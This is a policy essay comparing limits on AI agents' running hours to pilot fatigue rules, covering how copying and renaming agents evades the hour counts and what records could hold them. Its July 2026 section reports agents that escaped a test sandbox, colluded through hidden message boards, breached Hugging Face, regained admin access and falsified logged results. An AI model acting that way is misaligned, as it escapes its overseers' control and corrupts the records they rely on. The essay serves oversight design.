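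An agent would struggle to take over the pilot's half of this duty. A pilot remembers recent flights and could lose their career for lying about them. An agent that restarts with an empty context has no record of its earlier hours unless somebody saved one, and a copy has no record of what the other copies are doing. The party sharing the duty with the operator would have to be another company with its own records, such as the model provider, which could refuse to start a run that the operator should not have scheduled.

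### How copying breaks the count

Suppose a rule limits each agent to 60 hours a week. An operator with more work than that makes 99 copies of its agent and runs all 100 for 60 hours each. Together they work 6,000 hours that week, about as much as 36 agents running nonstop, and each stays within the limit. If the 60 hours applied to the operator's total instead, each of the 100 could run for only 36 minutes a week.

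The operator could also stop an agent at hour 60 and restart it under a new name with the same notes. Or it could move the agent to a newer model version at hour 55 and start a new count, although the new model would be working from the old files. Splitting the work can also leave hours uncounted. An agent that starts ten sub-agents and works alongside them for six hours uses 66 agent-hours in total, but a clock on the main agent shows six.

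Companies do all of these things for ordinary reasons, such as finishing sooner or getting a better model, so a badly defined limit would fail even if nobody tried to evade it.

Under a 60-hour weekly limit, 100 copies of an agent could work 6,000 hours in total if each copy has its own count. Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to keep an agent's work from getting worse over a long run, separate counts make sense, because a fresh copy doesn't get worse when another copy works. But a copy made at hour 50 starts with 50 hours of context and notes, so its count should also start at 50. A hundred such copies would then have ten hours left each, or 1,000 in total.

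If the purpose is to limit total harm, all the agents' hours should be added together. At the constant hazard of 0.001 per hour used earlier, one agent's 60 hours produce 0.06 expected failures, while a combined 6,000 hours produce six. The time needed for review also grows in proportion to the hours worked. If the agents each make 22.5 changes an hour, the coding agent's rate, and each change takes one minute to read, reviewing the week's 6,000 hours of work would take 2,250 hours.

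Copies of an agent are also likely to make the same mistakes, because they share the same weights and perhaps the same notes. Two tired pilots on different flights will mostly make separate errors, but an unusual date format that confuses one of 100 copies may confuse them all on the same afternoon. The expected number of failures is no higher than for 100 unrelated agents, but many failures at once are much harder to repair.

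### Six ways to group the hours

To compare the options, suppose the 100 copies work on 20 tasks, with five copies on each task. Each copy works its 60 hours in five 12-hour runs. The company pays for half the copies through one account and half through another.

| Hours grouped by | Largest total | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 12 | A long unbroken stretch | Restarts and copies |
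| Named agent | 60 | Repeated runs under one name | Copies and new names |
| Task | 300 | Copies, successors and new model versions on the same job | A large job divided into many small tasks |
| Account | 3,000 | All work paid for through one account | Second accounts, and models on the company's own computers |
| Deploying organisation | 6,000 | All the company's agents | Contractors and subsidiaries |
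| Model version | 6,000, plus every other customer's hours | Heavy use of a model that may have a shared fault | A switch to another version |

If a weekly cap applied to the combined hours of every copy of a model version, customers would use up each other's hours. A hospital might lose its agent on Thursday because an advertising firm had a busy week. Grouping by version is more useful when someone finds a fault, because the provider can then stop every copy, much as regulators ground a type of aircraft.

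Adding hours together by organisation penalises large organisations. A company in which 6,000 employees each watch an agent for one hour reaches the same total as the company with 100 agents, even if nobody watches those 100 agents. Dividing the total by the number of people who review the work would be fairer. It would also make it harder to stay under the limit by creating a subsidiary, because the subsidiary would need its own reviewers.

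Account limits have the advantage that AI companies already enforce them, but they suit billing better than safety, because an account may contain one agent that has badly degraded over a long run or 50 that have just started.

For wear, the task is probably the best of these groupings, because an agent's successor stays in the same count. But the operator decides what a task is, so "Build the website" could be one task or 50. An operator that wanted an honest count could add up the hours of all agents that write to the same files, whatever their names, versions or tasks. Copying or renaming an agent would then not lower the count. Agents that kept separate files but found another way to exchange information would still escape the count, as happened on a large scale in 2026.

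### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

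OpenAI withheld the exact limits on each run, but many agents ran for several days. The earliest runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and many agents stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July, so none of those agents could have run for more than about 100 hours.

A limit of 60 hours per agent would have stopped the earliest agents at about 09:00 on 10 July, about 20 hours before the attack began. But it would not have affected the agents OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, which had run for at most 49.5 hours when the large group stopped on 12 July. Agents that found the message board during the attack joined in very quickly.

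The work could also continue after an agent stopped. About ten hours after starting the main message board, one agent sent its findings to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then organised a large part of the agents' joint work. Counting each agent's hours separately would have treated the two as unrelated workers.

Individual budgets had a harmful side effect. Some agents recruited others for experiments that could ruin the recruits' chances of completing their own tasks. They picked agents near the end of their runs, which had less to lose. A weekly limit could regularly put agents in that position, at least among models that cooperate in this way.

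Some evidence also favours shorter runs. OpenAI found in its technical report that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work, measured by their reasoning allowance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to agents with an extremely large allowance. A tight cap on each run might therefore have kept many agents off the board.

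This doesn't show that the agents got worse as they worked. Even if the chance of finding the board stays the same from hour to hour, an agent that runs longer is more likely to find it at some point. A weekly limit would add little to a cap on each run unless it applied to the agents' combined hours.

Stopping many agents at once seems to have worked better. The group that stopped on 12 July included all 11 agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. Nobody planned this as a safety measure. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs unexpectedly, but they don't know which one.

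A reset alone had already failed to stop agents from building message boards. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the storage system that agents had been using for an earlier board, which erased their messages. By 8 July, agents had built a new board. OpenAI believes that training had reinforced this behavior in the model, so resetting context or files would not have removed it.

On 19 July, agents using a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. If hours had been counted separately for each model version, the count for these agents would have started at zero, although they were continuing from earlier work.

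Grouping hours by task would have caught more and would probably have prevented much of the attack, but only by ending most of the test. The test had 898 tasks. If 20,000 agents had divided them evenly, each task would have had about 22 agents, and they would have used up a shared limit of 60 hours per task in less than three hours.

It also would not have shown that agents on different tasks had started working together. Osogami has no solution for this case, in which separate agents end up cooperating by chance. But the agents had something in common that OpenAI could have noticed, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

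The best argument for an automatic limit comes from a decision people made before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and saw that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A fixed limit on the whole test would not have depended on their judgement, although it would have helped only if it had expired at the right time.

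OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved the system with hindsight, so this result may overstate how well the system would catch a different kind of incident. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt tests by workload, agent type or task, which would let responders stop a group of agents without first identifying every member.

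### What could hold the record

Any shared count of hours needs a record that persists when an agent is copied or restarted. The main options for this record differ in how much they reveal about the people who use the agents.

| Record | In use today | What it can measure | What it reveals about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Yes, within individual systems | Nothing by itself, but it links runs | Which services the agent uses, if all of them see the same identifier |
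| Operator's log | Yes | Running time, tokens and sub-agents | Possibly all the agent's work, including private messages |
| Model provider's metering | Yes | Usage by each account | Usage patterns, while the provider also handles the text itself |
| Cloud provider's metering | Yes | Computer time rented by each customer | When and how much the customer computes |
| Licensed chips | A proposal for AI chips | Operations on each chip | How quickly the owner uses up each licence |

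*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software for a long-lived agent. The software creates an identifier on the first run and never changes it. It logs every model call, tool use and piece of delegated work, recording the model, number of tokens and elapsed time for each. The entries form a tree, with sub-agents' work filed under the agent that started them.

Adding up the branches gives a total for the agent and all its helpers, which carries over if the operator changes the model. During a 23-day trial with one operator, the software made 24,035 entries in this log. The software also limits how many levels of sub-agents may start further sub-agents, with a default of three. That limit alone doesn't keep the total down, because if every agent could start four others, three levels would already allow 84 sub-agents.

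Installing the software a second time would create a second identifier and a new count. Copying the whole folder would leave two agents using the same identifier. To add up hours, an inspector needs only the identifier, the parent agent, and the start and end times, not the emails and remembered facts that the software also records.

A secret digital key can prove that a message comes from a particular agent, but copying the agent may copy the key too. In the July incident, agents chose their own names, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began signing their messages with keys. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

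A more reliable scheme would have an outside company keep the list of identifiers and refuse to let two runs use the same one at once. The company would also have to control who gets a new identifier, or an operator could ask for 100. If an agent showed the same identifier to every service, a bank, a pharmacy and an employer could combine their records about its user. Giving each service a different identifier avoids this, but then only the company that issued them can add up the hours.

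Logs need to be protected from tampering by the agents they describe. In about 7% of the transcripts from the July incident, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. The cases investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so they are enough to count how long an agent ran but not to separate time spent working from time spent waiting.

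Cloud metering is harder for an agent to falsify, because it happens outside the agent's environment. But it measures server time, so a customer who rents a server for a week has used 168 hours whether the server ran 25 agents, one or none. A customer can also spread work across several cloud companies or use its own computers. A complete total would require these companies to share their records, which would show a regulator, and possibly competitors, how busy each customer was.

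Licensed chips could cover privately owned computers as well. The issuer would send each chip a digitally signed licence for a fixed number of operations. The chip would subtract the operations it performed and stop, or slow down, when none were left. Each licence would need a serial number so that the owner couldn't load it twice. The issuer wouldn't have to see what the chip was computing.

Suppose a group of chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixty hours at full speed would use

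10¹⁵ × 60 × 3,600 = 2.16 × 10²⁰ operations.

The coding agent in the earlier example uses about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, not counting those needed to read text. These chips could therefore run 25 such agents at once, for 1,500 agent-hours on a 60-hour licence.

The licence's cap on computation would apply no matter how often the operator copied or renamed an agent. But the licence would not distinguish 25 agents working for 60 hours each from one agent working for 1,500 hours, and older chips without the feature would be exempt. When a licence ran out, any other work on the same chips would also stop, including programs people used to check the agents.

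## Exceptions, costs and permission by evidence

A chip that stops when its licence runs out could stop an agent halfway through a payment. Aviation regulators face a more dangerous version of this problem, because a pilot can reach the weekly limit during a flight.

### Extending a shift

When unforecast weather, a broken part or another unexpected problem delays a flight, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight duty period extensions* allows a longer extension of a pilot's duty period after takeoff than before it.

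| | Before takeoff | After takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Longest extension | Two hours past the normal shift limit | As long as the crew needs to land safely at the destination or an alternate airport |
| Weekly and 28-day duty limits | Still apply | The crew may exceed them |
| When the airline must report to the FAA within ten days | The shift ran more than 30 minutes past its limit | The same, or the crew exceeded a weekly or 28-day limit by any amount |
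| What follows | If the airline could have controlled the cause, it must act within 30 days to prevent a repeat | The report only has to describe what happened |

Suppose a pilot with 50 hours of flight duty in the past week starts a ten-hour shift, and none of those 50 hours will drop out of the weekly total before the shift ends. Just before the last flight, a fault delays departure by an hour. The airline can't use the two-hour extension because the weekly total would reach 61 hours, which is over the limit, so it has to find another pilot or cancel the flight. If instead the flight leaves on time and fog closes the destination after takeoff, the crew can fly to another airport, even if that brings the pilot's total to 61 hours.

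The exception would be easy to abuse if airlines could call any delay unexpected. The FAA's *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), a notice to its inspectors, gives the example of an airline that doesn't foresee a severe storm because it failed to check weather reports that clearly showed it. Checking the reports was within the airline's control. Inspectors may also ask whether the airline had time to bring in another crew and chose not to. In a legal interpretation, the FAA repeats its earlier view that a five-minute traffic delay doesn't justify a two-hour extension.

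### Where an agent can safely stop

A pilot who runs out of hours before takeoff leaves the aircraft parked safely at the gate. An agent can also stop safely at some points in its work but not at others. Software that ends a run at exactly 60 hours might stop the agent after it has taken money out of one account but before it has put the money into another.

The operator could copy the pilot rules' distinction between the ground and the air. The agent would start a step that it can't leave half done only if it had enough time left to finish it. With a 12-hour limit, a database change that may take three hours would have to start by hour 9. If the change unexpectedly took four hours, the agent would finish it and start nothing new, and the operator would record the overrun and look for the cause.

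This exception should apply only when an agent runs out of time. If somebody stops an agent because it is doing damage, letting it finish the step could make things worse. The exception also needs a limit on how long a step may be. A flight has an obvious beginning and end, but an operator could describe a whole week's work as one step that must not be interrupted.

Durable execution, a way of building software to survive crashes, solves part of the problem. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains, the software records the result of every step that affects the outside world. When it restarts, it skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record.

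An action can still happen without being recorded. Suppose an agent orders 500 parts, and the software stops after the supplier receives the order but before it records the result. On restarting, the agent finds no result and orders another 500. If both requests carry the same unique order number, the supplier can recognise the second as a duplicate. Otherwise, the agent has to ask the supplier whether the first order arrived before trying again.

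The article also warns that "Durable is not the same as correct". Durable execution can't replace a reset because, like a restart from a checkpoint, it restores a bad choice of supplier along with everything else.

Handing the task over to a fresh agent can remove some of the errors, but the new agent needs more than a list of completed steps. In the ordering example, a manager may have approved a price of $10 per part. If the supplier now wants $12, the new agent needs to be told that the approval doesn't cover it. It also needs a list of the replies still expected, and somebody has to receive any that arrive between the two runs.

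The long wait for a delivery is a good time for that agent to stop. An agent that watches servers for break-ins has no such quiet period, so its replacement should start before it finishes. The two could run together for 15 minutes while the operator checks that the new one is receiving alerts.

### Why cargo airlines are exempt

The FAA first proposed the same rules for passenger and cargo airlines, but the final rule in 2012 made them optional for cargo-only flights because of their cost. The table combines the FAA's original estimates with the revised ones it announced in the Federal Register (2014).

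| | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger airlines, 2012 | $390 million | $376 million to $716 million |
| Cargo airlines, 2012 | $306 million | $20.35 million to $32.55 million for avoiding one fatal accident |
| Cargo airlines, 2014 | About $452 million | About $3 million to $10 million |

Even the higher estimate from 2014 covers only about 2% of the cost. Cargo pilots get no less tired than passenger pilots, but far fewer people are on board if they crash. The 2012 value of avoiding an accident depended on the size of the crew.

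The FAA judged the passenger rule more generously. In its main estimate, the benefits were $14 million less than the costs, but the agency argued that benefits it had not given a dollar value made up the difference.

The Independent Pilots Association, which represents UPS pilots, went to court in December 2011. While preparing its defence, the FAA found errors in its estimate of the cargo airlines' costs and asked the court to pause the case. The revised 2014 analysis made the case for including cargo airlines look even weaker.

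The pilots' unions objected to the FAA considering costs at all. Congress had told the FAA to base the rule on the best available science and listed 12 matters to consider, none of which was cost. The unions cited a Supreme Court decision on air pollution, in which the agency could not consider costs because the law did not mention them. The FAA replied that Congress had also let it consider any other matter it thought appropriate. It preferred a later decision, on power plants' water intakes, in which the Court held that the agency could decide whether to consider costs when the law did not mention them.

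The unions' safety argument is easier to follow. *Regulating Rest* (Werfelman, 2012) reports their complaint that night flying and time-zone changes, which the FAA itself says worsen fatigue, are more common in cargo work. Cargo aircraft also share airspace with passenger aircraft. A union president said that an optional rule made "as much sense as allowing truckers to opt out of drunk driving laws".

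The exemption appears to remain in force. In June 2026, the regulations in the eCFR still included a separate clause, *Fatigue risk management system*, which the FAA added in 2012 for cargo airlines that stay under the older rules.

Regulators could limit how long an agent runs when it pays suppliers but not when it drafts slides, because an agent that has become less reliable over a long run might do a lot of harm in the first job and little in the second. But the operator shouldn't be the only one to estimate the harm. If the agent sends wrong invoices, much of the harm falls on customers, and the operator has less reason to count their losses than its own.

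### India's longer weekly rest and the IndiGo cancellations

India's recent experience shows what can happen when an airline isn't ready for a stricter limit. Its aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced new duty rules in January 2024. According to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA's FDTL Rules*, the first phase took effect on 1 July 2025 and raised weekly rest to 48 consecutive hours. The previous minimum was 36 hours (Business Today, 2025). The change cut the maximum time in which airlines could schedule each pilot from 132 to 120 hours a week, a reduction of 9%.

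The second phase, in November, dealt mainly with night work. It extended the definition of night by an hour, to cover midnight to 6 a.m. (Sam, 2026, *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*). It also allowed pilots only two landings in that period and limited many night duties to ten hours.

IndiGo carries most of India's domestic passengers and ran about 2,300 flights a day, many of them late at night or early in the morning. The airline told the regulator that it needed 2,186 captains for its Airbus A320 family aircraft in October and 2,422 in November (Connected to India, 2025). It had 2,357 available for December. If it needed as many in December as in November, it was 65 captains short, less than 3% of the number it needed.

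Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR (2026). At 2,300 flights a day, the cancellations were more than a third of its schedule. The shortage of captains seems far too small to explain this on its own, but a monthly total doesn't show whether the right pilot is in the right city, and one missing captain can disrupt every later flight scheduled for the aircraft and the rest of the crew.

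The regulator responded on 5 December by relaxing its rules. It exempted IndiGo's A320 fleet from the new night limits until 10 February 2026, as Asianet Newsable (2025) reported. It also let pilots working as its inspectors return to flying for IndiGo, according to Tripathi. For all airlines, it withdrew a ban on counting leave as weekly rest. A pilot who took two days' leave could therefore return to work without a separate 48-hour rest that week.

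Four days later, the regulator ordered IndiGo to cut its flights by 5% (Sinico, 2025, *IndiGo ordered to cut flights by 5%*). A similar cut before November might have prevented much of the disruption.

A committee appointed by the regulator found that IndiGo had focused too heavily on getting the most out of its crews and aircraft. It also blamed poor preparation for the rules, weak software and management failures. Business Today (2026) summarises part of the problem as "thin buffers". The regulator fined the airline 222 million rupees, most of it a daily penalty for the 68 days from 5 December to 10 February.

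The relaxations lasted much longer than the emergency. In October 2026, the regulator extended the remaining ones for a third time, to 31 March 2027. They allow a third night landing at certain hours if the pilot then rests for twice as long as the duty. Airlines say the full rules could require about 25% more pilots. Pilots' groups say repeated extensions let airlines avoid hiring the extra pilots. The regulator has promised no further easing after March, but Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports that pilots are still asking the regulator to restore the weekly rest provisions.

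The cancellations don't show that 48 hours of weekly rest is too much. That rule had been in force for five months when they began, so the night limits were probably the immediate trigger. IndiGo had almost two years' notice but too few spare pilots to absorb the change. The regulator then gave up part of the protection to keep aircraft flying.

Agent operators' spare capacity also depends on people, even though they can start another copy of an agent in minutes. Suppose a company has ten agents that each need a two-hour review and reset every week, and one engineer with 18 hours for the job. Each week, one agent has to stay stopped. When a deadline approaches, the company will be tempted to let that agent run anyway, and it may be the one that most needs the reset.

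A company could find such shortages by testing the limit for a month before enforcing it. It would record when the limit would have stopped each agent, but let the agents continue. It might find that ten agents started at 09:00 on Monday would all reach 60 hours at 21:00 on Wednesday, when nobody is at work to review them. The company could then stagger their starts with almost no effort.

### Fatigue risk management systems

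Airlines can also ask to replace a fixed limit with evidence. The eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system* rule lets passenger airlines do this if the FAA approves a programme at least as safe as the limit it replaces. The programme must include a fatigue policy, training, a way for crews to report fatigue, monitoring of crews' fatigue, incident reports and an evaluation of how well the programme works.

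*Preparing Safety Cases for Operating Outside Prescriptive Fatigue Risk Management Regulations* (Gander, Mangie and colleagues, 2017) explains how an airline can request an exception. The airline specifies which rule it wants to depart from and on which flights. It then estimates the risk and explains how it will reduce that risk and keep checking it.

Their example comes from Delta Air Lines. On flights with three pilots, each takes one of three rest breaks. On shorter flights, the rules in practice made the landing pilot take the last break, so that they would have slept recently. Delta wanted to let landing pilots choose the second break, which many preferred because it fell between two meal services, when the cabin was quieter.

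The airline listed 4,151 flights scheduled for April 2014. It estimated that on the longest, a pilot who slept in the second break would have been awake for just over four hours when the descent began, compared with 50 minutes for one who slept in the third break. But more than a third of the flights were short enough for two pilots to fly legally with no sleep on board. The researchers also used body-clock studies to argue that the last break often came at a bad time for sleeping.

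To get direct evidence, the FAA suspended the rule for a study in which pilots filled in 280 surveys. Pilots slept for about the same time in the two breaks and felt about equally tired before landing. The FAA then asked for an equivalence test, because a small enough survey would almost never find a difference, even if one existed.

An equivalence test requires first choosing a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. Pilots slept an average of 85 minutes in the third break, and the researchers set the margin at 15% of that, or about 13 minutes. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7 minutes less to 8 minutes more, well inside the margin. The researchers advise caution, because they had no direct evidence that a 13-minute difference is harmless and the data didn't fit the test's assumptions well. The FAA approved the change in 2014.

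That is a lot of work for a choice between two breaks, especially since Delta's pilots usually took the second one before the rule existed. Gander and colleagues think the high standard is appropriate while airlines and regulators are still learning. Other successful requests were about bunks and extensions to daily limits. None of these examples tests whether an airline can safely exceed 60 hours in a week.

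There is little evidence that such systems work. *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* (2021), by Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues, reviewed 231 documents from many industries and found only five that evaluated a whole programme. One study randomly assigned Australian fire stations to a programme, and firefighters at those stations reported better sleep. Another recorded fewer accidents and near misses among truck drivers. But neither evaluated formal risk assessment, which the reviewers consider the core of these systems.

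The one aviation comparison found no difference in sleep, performance or reported fatigue between flights under such a system and flights under fixed rules. The reviewers take this to mean that the system is at least as safe. That is plausible, but the FAA's objection to Delta's first analysis applies here too, and a study that finds no difference can't support that conclusion unless it states how large a difference would matter.

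Sprajcer and colleagues suggest letting organisations choose between following tight limits on hours and managing the risk themselves in exchange for more flexibility. Organisations that want simplicity, or lack the staff and safety culture to manage the risk, would follow the tight limits.

### Longer runs for agents that earn them

An operator could follow the same steps to justify longer runs. Suppose agents that process refunds may run for 12 hours before a full reset, and the operator wants 24. The request would cover one model, one set of tools and one kind of job. During a trial, the operator would assign refunds at random to agents in their first 12 hours and agents in their second 12. Reviewers would check the results without knowing which agent had done the work.

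The operator would also have to choose a margin in advance. If a fraction *p* of refunds goes wrong in both groups and the largest acceptable increase is *m*, each group needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 0.842)² / *m*²

refunds. The two numbers in brackets set the test's strictness. They give an 80% chance of passing if there really is no difference, and at most a 5% chance if the error rate has risen by *m*.

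With an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, each group needs about 2,400 refunds. If the error rate is 0.1% and the margin is again half of it, each group needs about 49,000. A busy operator could still collect that many in weeks, which no airline could do with pilots. But the formula treats every refund as independent, and copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so the real number would be higher. The method fails for disasters, which is also the weak point of Osogami's proposal to extend agents' limits one action at a time.

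A 24-hour trial can't reveal errors that take a month to build up, so an operator that wanted to drop a weekly reset would need a much longer trial.

A fixed cap is much simpler to enforce, because checking a trial requires a statistician and access to the operator's data. Operators can get around a cap by copying or renaming agents, but they can also cheat in a trial, for example by giving the easy refunds to the agents that have run longest. Random assignment by an outsider would prevent this, but it wouldn't help if the agents could tell which of their refunds the reviewers were checking.

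Whether the trial is worth its cost depends on how many agents the operator has. Suppose a restart costs $20, as in the earlier example. Going from 12-hour to 24-hour runs saves seven restarts a week, or $140 for each agent that runs continuously. If checking each refund costs $5, a trial with 4,800 refunds costs $24,000. An operator with 100 agents recovers that in less than two weeks. With ten agents, it takes about 17 weeks, and by then the operator may have moved to a new model and need another trial.

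The biggest difference from aviation is that evidence about agents can go out of date quickly. Pilots today sleep in much the same way as the people in Delta's study, so that evidence remains useful for years. A trial with one AI model is weak evidence about the next, and a change to the tools or memory software could also make the results out of date. Permission for longer runs should lapse when the model, tools or memory software changes, and the agents should return to the 12-hour cap until a new trial is complete. The operator could shorten the wait by testing a new model on part of the work before switching the rest.

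A cap doesn't expire in this way, but a new model can make it wrong. If the model works reliably for a week, a 12-hour cap only wastes money. If it starts to fail after six hours, the cap is too loose, and an operator that measures nothing may not find out. Some monitoring is therefore worth paying for even under a fixed cap, though it can be much cheaper than a full trial.

Aviation combines the two approaches by applying a fixed limit by default and letting airlines use evidence to get an exception. This would suit agents too, since small operators could follow the cap and large ones could pay for trials. But airlines need the FAA's approval for an exception, while a company that sets its own limits on agents can approve its own. Such a company should at least give that decision to people who aren't responsible for meeting the agents' deadlines.
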